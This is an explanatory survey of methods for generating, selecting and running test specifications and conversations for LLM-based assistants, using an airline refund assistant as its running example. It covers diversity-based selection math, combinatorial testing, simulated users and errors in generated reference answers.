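Writing a decision tree takes work, and some newer methods start from the policy document instead. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract the rules and then combines them into situations where a request would break one or more. It keeps the five most important rules, which gives at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including an ordinary request that breaks none. A model removes contradictory combinations, and another agent searches the database for records that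 fit the rest.

With real records, testers can check how the assistant handles false claims, such as a passenger saying she booked this morning when her record shows she booked last week. Neither the airline's rule nor its decision tree covers passengers who get the date wrong, but the assistant will encounter some. The limit of five rules is a drawback for an airline with a long policy. Abichandani and colleagues also caution that their checks can't guarantee that the model extracted every rule correctly.

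*MANTRA* (2026) is designed for longer documents. It divides a manual into sections, uses a model to find references between them, and writes scenarios from groups of sections. This could help if the airline put its refund rule in one section and an exception in another.

### Types of user and question

*Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, DataMorgana, whose users describe who will ask questions and how, instead of describing what the system should do. In a configuration file, they give each category a plain-language description and, optionally, a probability. A team that expects 80% of its questions to come from the public and 20% from specialists can ask for a test set with those proportions.

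To build each question, the tool then picks a category of user and several categories of question according to their probabilities, and picks a document at random. It sends all of this to a language model, which writes three candidate questions with answers. Finally, it removes candidates that don't fit the categories or whose answers don't match the document, and picks one of those left.

The standard categories classify questions by whether they ask for a short fact or an explanation, whether the user first gives some personal background, how long and formal the wording is, and how closely it follows the document. If a document gives the Amazon's "average discharge", one question might use the same phrase while another asks how much water runs through the river. These choices give 32 combinations. For a medical collection, Filice and colleagues added four types of user (patients, doctors,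 clinical researchers and public health authorities), which raises the total to 128.

Some combinations of requirements make little sense, such as a question that must begin with the user's background and also be a web search of fewer than seven words. The early version of DataMorgana did not check for such conflicts, and Filice and colleagues left open whether the model and the final filter could handle them.

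One experiment compared DataMorgana with a plain prompt that gave the same instructions for every document. Each method used the same language model to produce 2,019 questions about 147 articles on COVID-19 and related viruses. With the plain prompt, 92% of the questions shared a sequence of four words with another question. With DataMorgana, 37% did, about the same as for questions biomedical experts had written about these articles.

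The question categories accounted for most of the improvement. Removing them raised the figure back to 91%, while removing the user types raised it only to 40%. DataMorgana increased the variety of the questions' meaning less than that of their wording. The average similarity in meaning between questions fell from 0.301 with the plain prompt to 0.249, compared with 0.182 for the experts' questions.

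These categories would be useful for testing the refund rule, since passengers might ask about it in a few keywords or in a long story about a sick relative. But DataMorgana takes each question's answer from a single document and has no equivalent of the Then clause, so a developer could not use it to require that the assistant check the booking before answering or refuse certain requests. It is better suited to varying the questions for a specification than to replacing the specification.

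### Vague and missing requirements

Research on ordinary software shows how much the written input matters. Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei (2026), in *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models*, collected 500 feature requests from four products of one software company. Each request had a user story (a sentence about what a user wants and why) and a more detailed description of the requirements. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini to turn these into scenarios.

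Six experienced testers rated 200 scenarios from each model. Claude's scenarios averaged 4.06 out of 5, GPT-4's 3.79 and Gemini's 3.39. Rathnayake and colleagues then used another model, DeepSeek, to rate scenarios generated from different inputs. GPT-4's scenarios scored 4.63 when the model had both the story and the description, 4.35 with only the description, and 3.33 with only the story. The other two models also did much worse with only the story.

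Rathnayake and colleagues prompted the models only for "the most important happy path scenario", meaning one in which nothing goes wrong. The ratings therefore show that models can write a good scenario for a passenger who is entitled to a refund and gets it, but not whether they would also write one for a passenger who must be refused. The study leaves errors and unusual cases to future work. Newer models may write better scenarios than the old ones tested, but they would still have no access to an airline's rule about cancelled flights if nobody had written it down.

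Some methods create difficult cases by altering successful ones. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) has a model read an agent's instructions and tools, write scenarios in which everything works, and then create adversarial versions by changing what the tools return. These versions can show how the agent reacts to bad data, but the original scenarios still depend on the agent's existing instructions and tools.

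Vague requirements affect each method differently. If the airline's rule said only that passengers may get refunds "in exceptional circumstances", free generation would probably repeat the phrase in the Then clause and leave the judge model to interpret it. ASSERT would suggest some exceptional circumstances, which might not be the ones the airline meant. TestSmith might write tests that contradict each other. Microsoft tells developers that "Vague specifications still produce vague scenarios" and recommends narrow definitions with clear limits.

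Missing requirements are harder to notice because they don't cause any test to fail. An assistant could pass every test for the refund rule and still give the wrong answer to a passenger whose flight the airline cancelled. Microsoft warns that generated conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and that its tool does not replace human review, expert knowledge or monitoring after release. Airline staff who handle refund complaints would probably spot the missing case immediately.

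## Selecting a small and varied set of specifications

A language model can write far more specifications than a team can practically test. Bhagat and colleagues turn each specification they use into 70 questions, so testing all 300 candidates in their pool would take up to 21,000 questions and as many judged answers. They select 30, using software that looks for specifications that differ in meaning and together draw on many documents. A random 30 would probably include several versions of the same idea, because one model wrote the whole pool.

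### Similarity and volume

The software turns each specification into an embedding. It then calculates how similar any two specifications are from their embeddings, e_i and e_j:

> K_ij = exp(−γ‖e_i − e_j‖²)

The double bars stand for the distance between the two embeddings. Identical specifications have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate controlled by γ. At a distance of 1, the similarity is 0.90 if γ is 0.1, 0.37 if γ is 1, and almost zero if γ is 10. Bhagat and colleagues describe γ as a tuning parameter but don't report the value they used. If γ is too high, even near-repeats look unrelated, so the software can't distinguish them from new ideas.

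The similarities form a matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each specification. The determinant of this matrix is a single number that measures the variety of the whole set. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) explains the determinant as a squared volume. Each specification is like an arrow of length 1, and similar specifications point in similar directions. Two arrows form the sides of a parallelogram, and the determinant is its squared area. If their similarity is 0.1, the arrows are nearly at right angles and the squared area is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. If it is 0.9, the parallelogram is narrow and the squared area is 0.19. If the arrows are identical, the area is zero. For three arrows, the determinant is the squared volume of a slanted box, and the same calculation works for 30 arrows.

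The software looks for the set S with the highest value of this objective:

> F(S) = log det(K_S + λI) + α × (number of documents covered)

K_S is the similarity matrix for the set, and log is the natural logarithm. λI adds λ to each diagonal entry of K_S, which is a specification's similarity to itself. The other term is document coverage, the number of distinct documents that the specifications draw on, and α sets the weight of each document.

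### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

There are about 10⁴¹ ways to choose 30 specifications from 300, so no computer can compare them all. The software uses a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty set, calculates how much each candidate would raise F, adds the best one, and repeats until the set has 30. This required fewer than 9,000 calculations and took about a second.

A greedy algorithm never reconsiders an early choice, so it can perform very poorly on some problems. It does well here because both terms of F are submodular, meaning that adding an item gains less the more the set already contains. *Discovering Valuable Items from Massive Data* (2015) defines this formally. If A is a subset of B, and v is an item outside B, then adding v to A must raise the function by at least as much as adding v to B.

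Document coverage has this property because a document counts only the first time a specification draws on it. The determinant term has it because a new arrow adds volume only through the part of it that points in a new direction, and that part gets smaller as the set grows. The sum of the two terms also has the property when α is positive.

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that a greedy algorithm always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable value of such a function, provided the function is zero for the empty set and never falls when an item is added. Suppose the greedy set scores less than the best possible set of 30 items. Adding all 30 of those items to the greedy set would close the gap, so at least one of them would close at least a thirtieth of it alone. The greedy algorithm picks an item at least as good, so after 30 steps at most (29/30)³⁰,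 or about 36%, of the original gap remains.

Bhagat and colleagues set λ to 1. They say the λ term keeps the matrix positive definite and the calculation stable, but its value also determines whether the guarantee applies. The diversity gain from a new specification is log(λ + r), where r ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the new specification the existing set fails to account for. When λ is 1, the gain is log(1 + r), which is never negative.

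A smaller λ would break the guarantee. If λ were 0.01 and the set contained one specification, adding an exact copy would lower the diversity term by 3.9. *Determinant-based Fast Greedy Sensor Selection Algorithm* (2019) includes a correction for this in its own version of the guarantee, and the correction is zero at λ = 1.

But setting λ to 1 also makes the software less sensitive to repetition. When the set already contains one specification, a completely unrelated one adds log 2, or 0.693, while an exact copy still adds 0.405.

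### How much a document is worth

The following example is invented, not taken from Bhagat and colleagues' data. Suppose the airline assistant's suite already contains specification B, about compensation for a delayed flight. Candidate C, about the type of aircraft, has a similarity of only 0.1 to B, but it requires only the flight database, which B already uses. Candidate D, about compensation for a cancelled flight, has a similarity of 0.9 to B, but it requires a policy document that B doesn't.

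When the set contains one specification and λ is 1, a candidate with similarity s has a diversity gain of log((4 − s²)/2). The results are:

| Candidate | Similarity to B | New documents | Diversity gain | Total gain if α = 1 | Total gain if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, aircraft type | 0.1 | 0 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| D, cancelled flight | 0.9 | 1 | 0.467 | 1.467 | 0.567 |

The choice is D when α is 1 and C when α is 0.1, and it changes at an α of about 0.224. Neither is obviously wrong, since a tester might well want to know whether the assistant confuses the rules for delays and cancellations.

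As printed, Bhagat and colleagues' algorithm adds the two gains without α, which is the same as setting α to 1. A diversity gain never exceeds 0.693, so at this setting one extra document always outweighs any difference in meaning. The diversity term would only break ties between candidates that add the same number of documents.

Coverage outweighs diversity just as heavily in the totals. Thirty completely unrelated specifications would have a diversity score of 30 × 0.693, or about 20.8, and 30 copies of the same one would score 3.4. The difference adds as much to F as covering about 17 more documents, and the set selected for the celebrity trivia assistant covered 335. If 335 were the most that any set could cover, a set of near-copies that covered them all would still reach about 95% of the best possible F. The 63% guarantee therefore does very little to ensure variety in meaning.

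The airline assistant is different because its selected set covered only ten documents. Once a few specifications have covered all ten, no remaining candidate can add coverage, so the remaining picks depend on differences in meaning. The same α can therefore have very different effects on two systems. Counting the share of documents covered instead of the number would make the systems easier to compare.

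### Results against random and max-min selection

Bhagat and colleagues compared their method with random selection and with max-min selection. Max-min selection also adds one candidate at a time, choosing the one whose nearest neighbour in the set is furthest away. It ignores documents. For each method, they added up the distances between all 435 pairs in the chosen 30 and counted the documents covered. These are the results with one of the two embedding models they tried:

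| Assistant | Measure | Random | Max-min | Bhagat and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity trivia | Summed distance | 155.6 | 195.2 | 198.6 |
| | Documents covered | 221 | 335 | 335 |
| Sports trivia | Summed distance | 158.3 | 183.5 | 188.8 |
| | Documents covered | 113 | 170 | 170 |
| Airline | Summed distance | 206.7 | 260.4 | 279.8 |
| | Documents covered | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Bhagat and colleagues' method and max-min are both clearly better than random selection on these measures. Their method's advantage over max-min is much smaller, at about 2% of the summed distance for celebrity trivia, 3% for sports and 7% for the airline. In all three rows, the two methods cover the same number of documents, although Bhagat and colleagues write that theirs consistently outperforms the others on every metric. With the other embedding model, their method covered two more documents than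 max-min for celebrity trivia and one fewer for sports.

Those ties are surprising, because if α was 1, the software mostly optimised for covering documents and should have beaten a method that ignores them. Both methods may have covered nearly every document that any candidate could reach, or the experiments may have used a smaller α than the printed algorithm implies.

The comparison also favours the new method because the metrics resemble its objective. Documents covered is one of the two terms of F, and summed distance is similar to the other. A third metric, variance diversity, adds almost no information because it equals the summed distance divided by 450 in 17 of the 18 results. Bhagat and colleagues do not report the smallest distance between any two chosen specifications, which max-min selection is designed to keep large. A set can have a high summed distance and still contain near-copies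 if its members form two tight groups far apart.

The average distance between entries in a collection can also miss differences that matter. *QD-Rec* (2026) uses a language model to generate varied recommendations. Its collection kept gaining entries that the model classified as new, but the average distance changed little after the first hundred or so evaluations, probably because the new entries were distinct ideas within a region that the collection already spanned.

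The guarantee applies to the 30 selected specifications but not to the 10 to 15 that usually pass the later check for suitable documents. If the only specification about time zones fails this check while three about refunds pass, the software doesn't choose a replacement. Checking the documents before selection would avoid the problem, because the greedy algorithm would then choose only from usable candidates.

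### Categories and combinations

Stratified sampling is a simpler way to get a varied set. Testers divide the candidates into groups and choose some from each. For the airline assistant, they might choose six specifications on each of flights, baggage, refunds, hotels, and requests the assistant should refuse.

The last group shows the advantage of stratified sampling. A specification in which the assistant must refuse to cancel a booking is close in meaning to one in which it explains how to cancel, and probably draws on the same policy, so the greedy algorithm would calculate little gain from adding it. With stratified sampling, the testers can make sure it is included, but only if they think to make refusals a group.

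ASSERT uses stratification when it generates test cases. In an internal study, Microsoft found roughly twice as many distinct patterns of failure with ASSERT as with an in-house method. It treats this figure as only "directional" because people find it hard to label types of failure consistently. ASSERT also differed from the in-house method in how it turned requirements into tests, so stratification may not be the reason for the improvement.

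Combinatorial testing is more systematic. Testers list several factors and the possible values of each, then build a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t factors. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several established tools that build covering arrays automatically.

Suppose the factors for refund questions are three types of ticket, three periods since booking, two ways of phrasing the request, and whether the passenger accepts the first answer. There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, but nine tests are enough to include every pair of values. If the assistant fails only when a flexible ticket is combined with a late cancellation, one of those nine tests will contain that pair. The tests could still miss a fault that requires three particular values at once.

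The saving is much greater with more factors. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues calculate in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) that eight features with five values each produce over 390,000 combinations. Running them all would take more than 20 days at five seconds per test.

This guarantee depends on how people define the factors. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, discusses two ways to define them. Testers can treat each altered version of an image as one value, or record the type of alteration and its strength as separate factors. The second choice allows a smaller set of tests but guarantees less coverage of interactions between particular image and text alterations. For the refund rule, vague values for the time since booking could again leave the 24-hour limit untested, even if the tests cover every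 pair.

### Diverse sets and representative sets

A determinantal point process uses the same idea of volume as Bhagat and colleagues, but it chooses sets at random. It gives each set a probability proportional to its determinant, so varied sets are more likely than repetitive ones. A team could use this to draw a new varied suite for every release. In practice, researchers often use a greedy algorithm to look for the most probable set, which is nearly the same as maximising the diversity term of F.

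There is little evidence that this is better than choosing at random. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) used it to choose a reference set of questions and found only a small improvement. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that it can even do harm when selecting a few prompts, from over 61,000 across 35 benchmarks, to reproduce the scores of 18 models on the full collection.

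With 80 randomly selected prompts, estimates of the models' scores on five broad capabilities had an average error of 21%. The error was 41% with greedy selection by determinant using cosine similarity, and 27% with a version based on covariance. With 120 prompts, the covariance version was slightly more accurate than random selection. Max-min selection was less accurate than random selection with 80 prompts (29% error) but more accurate with 200 (15% against 17%). Yao and colleagues suggest that most of the determinant methods relied too heavily on a single benchmark.

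The best method overall was facility location, which had an error of 14% with 80 prompts. Its objective is:

> f(A) = Σ_i max_{j∈A} w_ij

For every prompt i in the full collection, the method finds the most similar prompt j in the chosen set A and adds that similarity, w_ij, to the total. The total is high when every prompt in the collection is similar to one in A. The total is also a submodular function of A, so the same greedy algorithm works with the same 63% guarantee.

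A determinant objective favours specifications that are far from one another, including outliers, whereas facility location favours specifications that resemble many others. Selecting outliers might partly explain the low relevance ratings for the airline scenarios, but no one has tested this.

However, Yao and colleagues wanted to estimate scores, not find faults. A rare but serious fault may appear only in an unusual specification that resembles almost none of the other candidates. Facility location suits a team that wants to know how its system performs on the whole pool, but a determinant may still suit a team looking for unexpected faults. Even a perfectly representative subset would represent only the candidates the language model wrote, not what real passengers ask.

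### Using results to choose the next test

Unlike the methods above, quality-diversity search uses information about how the system performs. In the best-known version, MAP-Elites, the tester defines a grid of features, and the software keeps the best item it has found for each cell. In the procedure *DéjàQ* (2026) describes, the software picks an existing item, alters it, works out which cell the new version belongs in, and scores it. The software keeps the new version if the cell is empty or if the new version scores higher than the item already there.

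For the airline assistant, one axis of the grid could be the topic and the other the number of tool calls needed. Each test's score could be how often the assistant fails it. The grid would then hold the hardest test found for every combination of the two, including combinations that look easy and that a simple search for failures would neglect.

MAP-Elites is good at filling a grid. In *Diverse Prompts* (2025), it covered more than 60% of the feature space with high-quality prompts in 21 of 28 runs, compared with 6 for random search. But these were prompts that helped a model do well rather than tests that made a system fail. MAP-Elites also takes more computation, because the system has to answer every new test before the software can select which ones to keep.

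Another option is to select by risk, concentrating on areas where the system has already failed. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tried a mild version of this. Their software usually picks the input furthest from everything it has already tested. The modified version measures distance only from inputs that the system handled correctly, so it can test close to a known failure. It found failures sooner with every distance measure they tried, but with the best measure the average improvement was less than 1%. They argue that several similar failures can help a developer recognise a pattern.

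Choosing only the hardest items is a poor way to estimate overall performance. When Yao and colleagues selected the 80 most difficult prompts, the error was 69%. A suite built from known weaknesses would help in fixing the system but would make it look worse than it is.

A team with records of real conversations could also choose specifications by how often each situation occurs. This would cover common requests well but neglect rare ones, such as a passenger with medical equipment whose flight is rerouted. Mistakes in rare situations can be serious, so it makes sense to reserve some places for these situations. Teams can also keep the selection varied and weight the results by real usage.

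### Whether varied tests find varied failures

Bhagat and colleagues show that their 30 specifications are further apart than 30 chosen at random, but they did not compare how many faults, or how many kinds of fault, each selection method uncovers. Related experiments on individual test inputs give mixed results on whether more varied sets uncover more faults.

Yoon and colleagues tested 46 prompt templates for tasks such as reasoning and text classification, and measured how early each method of selecting test inputs found the failing ones. Selecting inputs whose sentence embeddings were far apart gave no statistically significant improvement over random selection. Selecting by compression distance, which treats two texts as close if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone, improved the measure by 7% on average.

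The results varied a lot by task. On a scale where random selection scores about 50, embeddings scored 67 for sorting encyclopedia descriptions into categories but only 26 for counting objects. Yoon and colleagues suggest that embeddings don't represent some kinds of input well. They may have a similar problem with specifications. "The passenger cancels 23 hours after booking" and "the passenger cancels 25 hours after booking" have almost the same embedding, but the right answers are opposite.

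Sorokin and colleagues looked at the kinds of failure as well as the number. They tested language models for unsafe answers, and they tested in-car assistants, two of them from BMW, that find places or control the windows, lights and heating. The test software combined features such as the type of restaurant, the politeness of the request and any added spelling errors, and a language model turned each combination into a request. One version of the software searched only for failures, while another also rewarded requests whose embeddings were far from those of earlier failures and regularly replaced weak candidates with distant ones.

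To compare variety fairly, they grouped all the failures into clusters and took the same number of failures from each method. On their open-source navigation assistant, the plain search found an average of 136 failures per run, and its sample covered 75% of the clusters. The diversified search, which rewards distance, found fewer failures, averaging 91 per run, but its sample covered 86% of the clusters. Random testing averaged about 50 failures per run, and its sample covered 82%.

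The diversified search's advantage over random testing disappears when all five systems are included, with failures from each method covering 78% of the clusters on average. The plain search covered 72%, and combinatorial testing, which included every combination of four features, covered 73%. The diversified search still found more failures than random testing on most systems, so its full results probably included more kinds of failure. Its main achievement was to search for failures without limiting itself to as few kinds as the plain search did.

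Although it included every combination of features, combinatorial testing did particularly badly at finding a wide range of failures in the open-source car-control assistant. It found slightly more failures per run than the diversified search (about 57 against 50), but in samples of equal size, its failures covered only 28% of the clusters, compared with 50% for the diversified search and 54% for random testing.

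Sorokin and colleagues built the clusters from embeddings of the requests and answers, which gives an advantage to methods that spread requests out in embedding space. Two clusters may also share a cause, and one cluster may have several causes, so the number of separate repairs needed would be a more useful count for a developer.

Testing with known faults avoids this difficulty. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, introduced seven defects into an airline agent and checked which test suites detected them. Each of 30 requirements had an ordinary, an unusual and a deliberately awkward test scenario. A suite of the 30 ordinary scenarios detected none of the defects. In 20 attempts, random mixtures of 30 scenarios from all three kinds detected only two defects. They detected one, which made the agent always hand the customer to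 a human, five times and the other once.

This is only modest evidence for choosing scenarios of different kinds, partly because the mixtures also changed which requirements the suite covered. Adding more types of simulated customer did not steadily help. Suites with four types made more detections than suites with eight, even though the suites with eight had slightly more scenarios.

One of the seven defects removed the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule from the agent's policy. That rule was not among the 30 requirements that the language model had taken from the policy, so none of the 90 scenarios tested it, and no method of selecting from them could have included a test for it.

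## From a specification to a runnable test

To turn a selected specification into a runnable test, a tester needs to add words for the user, data for the system to look up, and some way to recognise a right answer. Bhagat and colleagues have a language model write whole conversations in advance, with a reference answer for every question. Other testers also decide in advance what data the system's tools return, or let a simulated user respond to whatever the system says.

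### Finding documents that belong together

The celebrity trivia assistant answers from 721 Wikipedia pages. One of its specifications covers comparing two sports stars. When a user asks about the stars' awards and scores and then asks for a comparison, the assistant should report the awards and explain who was good at what.

The software first retrieves documents related to the specification. It ranks texts by how close their meaning is to the specification, and for tables it considers both contents and structure, such as column headings. It searches policy documents separately so that the conversations also test whether a system follows its rules. The celebrity assistant has no tables or policies, so the search returns only Wikipedia pages.

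Next, the software builds a graph that links documents with something in common. A language model lists the named entities in each text, including people, places, organisations, events, works of art and dates, and the software links texts that share an entity. It links tables that share a field. For example, a table of flights and a table of airports might both have a column of airport codes. When a specification needs both texts and tables, the software also links them by matching table entries with entities in the texts.

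It then uses depth-first search to find every chain of five linked documents. Starting from one document, it follows links until it has five, then goes back a step and tries a different link. It repeats this until it has tried every route from every starting document. If 20 documents all shared one entity, there would be 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 chains, counting each order separately. The printed algorithm writes a conversation for every chain, but the experiments used only ten conversations per specification.

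Two linked documents have something in common, but people wouldn't necessarily ask about them together. Dates count as entities, so a shared year is enough to link two documents. The published conversation for this specification starts with Zola Budd, who ran at the 1992 Olympics, then moves to Kevin Martin, who represented Canada in curling at that year's Winter Games, and then to Arvydas Sabonis, who won a basketball medal that summer. The year seems to be the main thing connecting them.

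### Instructions for the conversation

For each chain, GPT-4o receives the system description, the specification, the documents, the entities that link them and any relevant policies. It writes all seven questions and reference answers at once, and records each question's type, how it relates to the specification and which document its answer came from. Ten conversations of seven questions give 70 question-answer pairs per specification, although the two published airline conversations have only five questions each.

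The prompt allows only questions that require looking up information, not questions about opinions or feelings. Each question should build on the one before and avoid naming people or things directly. For example, the Budd conversation begins by asking about "the runner who competed for both Great Britain and South Africa". This makes the questions harder, because the assistant has to work out who the user means before it can look anything up. The model must also avoid asking directly about the outcome in the Then clause, just as the airline questions never mentioned time zones.

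An indirect description should fit only one answer. One question in the Budd conversation breaks this rule by asking for a basketball player who won a bronze medal at the 1992 Olympics. The reference answer is Sabonis, but his Lithuanian teammates also won bronze.

To check whether the assistant makes things up, at least one question must have no answer in the documents, and its reference answer should be "CANNOTANSWER". But the model that writes the question sees only the documents in the chain and any policies, while the assistant can search the whole collection. If another page contains the answer, the assistant could find it and still fail the test.

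The prompt also controls how the conversation moves between documents. The model first asks a question whose answer contains a linking entity, then asks another that refers to this entity indirectly and leads to the next document. The second question doesn't have to relate to the specification. If every move took two separate questions, five documents would need eight, more than the whole conversation contains. The model must use some questions for two purposes or leave documents out, and the Budd conversation covers only three people.

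The last question must have an answer and draw on all the earlier documents. In the Budd conversation, it is the only question that considers the athletes together. The other six questions count equally towards the specification's failure rate, so a high rate for "comparing sports stars" may have little to do with comparison.

### Three checks on the conversations

The first check is automatic correction, in which a language model retrieves more information about slightly ambiguous questions and revises their reference answers. In the second check, a model verifies that the conversation is coherent and follows the specification. Bhagat and colleagues call this check independent, but they built it into the last prompt of the correction step to save tokens.

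People rated celebrity conversations before and after these two steps. Corrections were made in 63.6% of cases and raised the share of correct reference answers from 74.1% to 81.4%. The share of coherent conversations rose from 63.7% to 70%. Most corrections added detail to answers that were already good enough, and the raters found that the extra detail did no harm.

In the third check, people verify that the questions are answerable and fit the specification. Bhagat and colleagues don't say whether these people also check that the reference answers are correct. Requiring every question to be answerable conflicts with the instruction to include an unanswerable one. None of the six published conversations has "CANNOTANSWER" as a reference answer, perhaps because one of the checks removed or rewrote the unanswerable questions.

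### Quality compared with human-written conversations

Bhagat and colleagues also compared human-written conversations with conversations that had passed the automatic checks but not the human one. The human-written ones came from QuAC for the celebrity assistant and from HybriDialogue, a similar dataset that includes tables, for the sports assistant. Each figure comes from 15 conversations with about 100 question-answer pairs.

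| Measure | Celebrity, generated | Celebrity, human-written | Sports, generated | Sports, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference answers | 81.4% | 87.1% | 84.3% | 90.0% |
| Answerable questions | 84.2% | 64.1% | 74.3% | 95.0% |
| Coherent conversations | 70.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% |

The raters also judged that 90% of the generated material in each set matched its specification. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that their generated conversations are comparable in quality to human-written ones. This is reasonable for correctness, since the gap is about six points in both sets and could be due to chance. But even at 81.4% correctness, about 13 of a specification's 70 reference answers would be wrong before the human check, which could distort the failure rate measured for that specification.

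Answerability is harder to interpret because a higher figure isn't necessarily better. If one question in seven is deliberately unanswerable, the highest possible score is 85.7%, so the celebrity conversations are close to what the prompt requires. The low figure for QuAC has a different cause. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) explains that the people who asked QuAC's questions could not see the article, which encouraged questions it didn't answer. Real users often can't see the documents either.

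Coherence is the clearest weakness of the generated conversations, which did much worse on it in both sets. The forced moves between documents are a likely reason. These percentages are rough because raters gave one score to each whole conversation.

Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation*, built conversations one turn at a time instead. After each question, a retriever looks for relevant passages and adds any new ones to a collection. A language model answers from this collection and writes the next question. Raters judged 96.7% of these conversations coherent and 73.1% of the answers correct. The share of correct answers was about the same as in Bhagat and colleagues' conversations before correction, but coherence was much higher. The comparison is only approximate, since the raters and models were different and the conversations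 had at most five questions.

Lee and colleagues also found that pairs of their raters agreed on whether an answer was correct 42% to 90% of the time, with an average of around 70%. Small differences in correctness between methods are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

Writing a whole conversation at once is faster than writing it turn by turn. Bhagat and colleagues measured 99 seconds for their whole-conversation method and 270 for the turn-by-turn method, and theirs also used about 6% fewer tokens.

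### Errors in the published reference answers

The end of the Budd conversation shows how a reference answer can go wrong. The first two reference answers list her 5,000-metre world records from 1984 and 1985. The last question refers to "the runner who set world records", but according to its reference answer, the records "are not mentioned in the provided documents". An assistant that described the records correctly would contradict that answer.

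The last answer in another celebrity conversation has the same problem. It should compare Howard Zinn, Drew Carey and Kate Millett, but it says there is no information about Carey or Millett, even though earlier answers describe them both. The correction step may have caused this by retrieving passages about only some of the people in the question.

A sports conversation has a different mistake, a reference answer about the wrong club. After an answer about Hawthorn, an Australian football club, the next question is about the training facilities of "this club", but the reference answer describes Richmond's. An assistant that correctly described Hawthorn's would be wrong according to the reference.

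### Questions that cannot react

Even in a conversation with perfect reference answers, the next question is fixed. In the Budd conversation, the third question is who represented Canada in curling at the 1992 Winter Olympics, and the fourth is about "this curler's" first major international championship. If the assistant names the wrong person or says it doesn't know, a real user would probably correct it or rephrase the question. The prewritten user goes on to the fourth question anyway, so one mistake can easily count as two.

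Testers can avoid this by replacing the assistant's earlier replies with the reference answers before asking the next question. This was the standard way of using QuAC. But replacing the replies also removes the assistant's mistakes, so the test can't show how one mistake leads to another.

Li and colleagues studied what happens without this help by replacing the reference answers in 100 QuAC conversations with those of the best system they had. This made 23% of the questions invalid. In 44% of these, a word or phrase no longer had anything to refer to. For instance, the system couldn't name a band's first song, so "it" had no referent in the next question, "How did it fare?" Another 39% didn't fit the conversation, and in the remaining 17% the correct answer had changed.

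Newer systems make fewer mistakes, so they would probably break fewer questions. But correct answers can break questions too. In 37% of the cases where a reference was lost, the system had given a different but correct answer to an open question.

Li and colleagues tried to repair the questions automatically by replacing unclear words with the names they originally referred to. Their software found 72% of the questions that needed this repair, and 72% of the questions it flagged needed it.

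### Scripted conversations with fixed data

Rehan also writes the user's turns in advance, but the tests need neither prose reference answers nor a judge model. The agent must end each turn by calling a special tool with separate fields for its decision, its place in the decision tree, its evidence and its message to the user. Its other tools return fixed replies. Ordinary code can then check the fields and the trace.

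If a passenger isn't entitled to a refund, the code could check that the agent looked up the booking before replying and that it decided to refuse. These checks still work if the model words the message differently each time, as it may.

Rehan uses the term "canary values" for the invented details hidden in the tools' replies. If a fake social security number from the booking record appears in the agent's message and the user never supplied it, the agent must have copied it from the record. But finding no match doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a search for the full number would miss a message that revealed only the last four digits.

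The fixed data also limits what these tests can reveal about a compound system. If a prepared reply always contains the right booking, the test can't show whether the real retriever would have found it. Bhagat and colleagues' conversations test the real retriever, but they depend on reference answers that may be wrong. A team could use scripted tests for strict rules and conversations to test how the whole system finds information.

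### Live conversations with a simulated user

A simulated user can react to what the system does. For its travel planner example, Microsoft gives ASSERT a limit of six turns and records every tool call, its inputs and results, and how the system routed the request.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how to build such a user. It tests language models on 490 scenarios whose requirements develop over a conversation. Each scenario contains a persona, hidden information and a series of aims that determine when the user reveals each fact. In one, a beginner wants a stock-tracking spreadsheet, then keeps adding features until it becomes a major software project. The user finally asks for a plan to build it in a couple of months, and the model should explain that this isn't realistic.

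The simulated user produces each turn in three steps. First, a language model reads the assistant's latest reply and notes what the assistant did, what it asked, and which requirements it has met or violated. Fixed rules then determine how the user should respond, for example by correcting a mistake, supplying information, pointing out a contradiction or moving on. Finally, a language model puts this response into words that suit the persona. A simulated airline passenger could provide a booking number when asked, or object if the assistant looked up the wrong flight.

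The fixed rules keep the conversation on course. When Chen and colleagues gave a language model all the information and let it choose what to say, the model often ended the conversation too early or went off topic before the final test.

They also tested whether a conversation made for one model could be reused for another. They took cases where one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the failing model the user turns from the passing model's conversation. It then passed 45.8% of the time. When they gave the passing model the user turns from the failing model's conversation, 54.2% of passes became failures. When models replayed user turns from their own earlier conversations, only 3.6% of results changed.

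These changes have little effect on the average. Across 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 36.5% with live conversations and 35% with reused ones. Reusing conversations may therefore be good enough for an overall score, but it is a poor way to identify the situations in which a particular system fails. A fixed script that stated each fact through a template gave a higher pass rate of 43.5%, probably because it made the requirements clearer.

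User corrections are another reason to use live conversations. According to *PersonaForge* (2026), users point out errors in 38.7% of real multi-turn conversations. A script can't reliably include these corrections because its writer doesn't know which errors the system will make.

Live conversations are harder to control and compare than scripted ones. *One Battle After Another* (2025) warns that live conversations can diverge in unplanned ways, whereas scripts give every model the same test. Simulated users also make mistakes. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automatic checker flagged 42.7% of their turns for defects such as repetition or ignoring the context.

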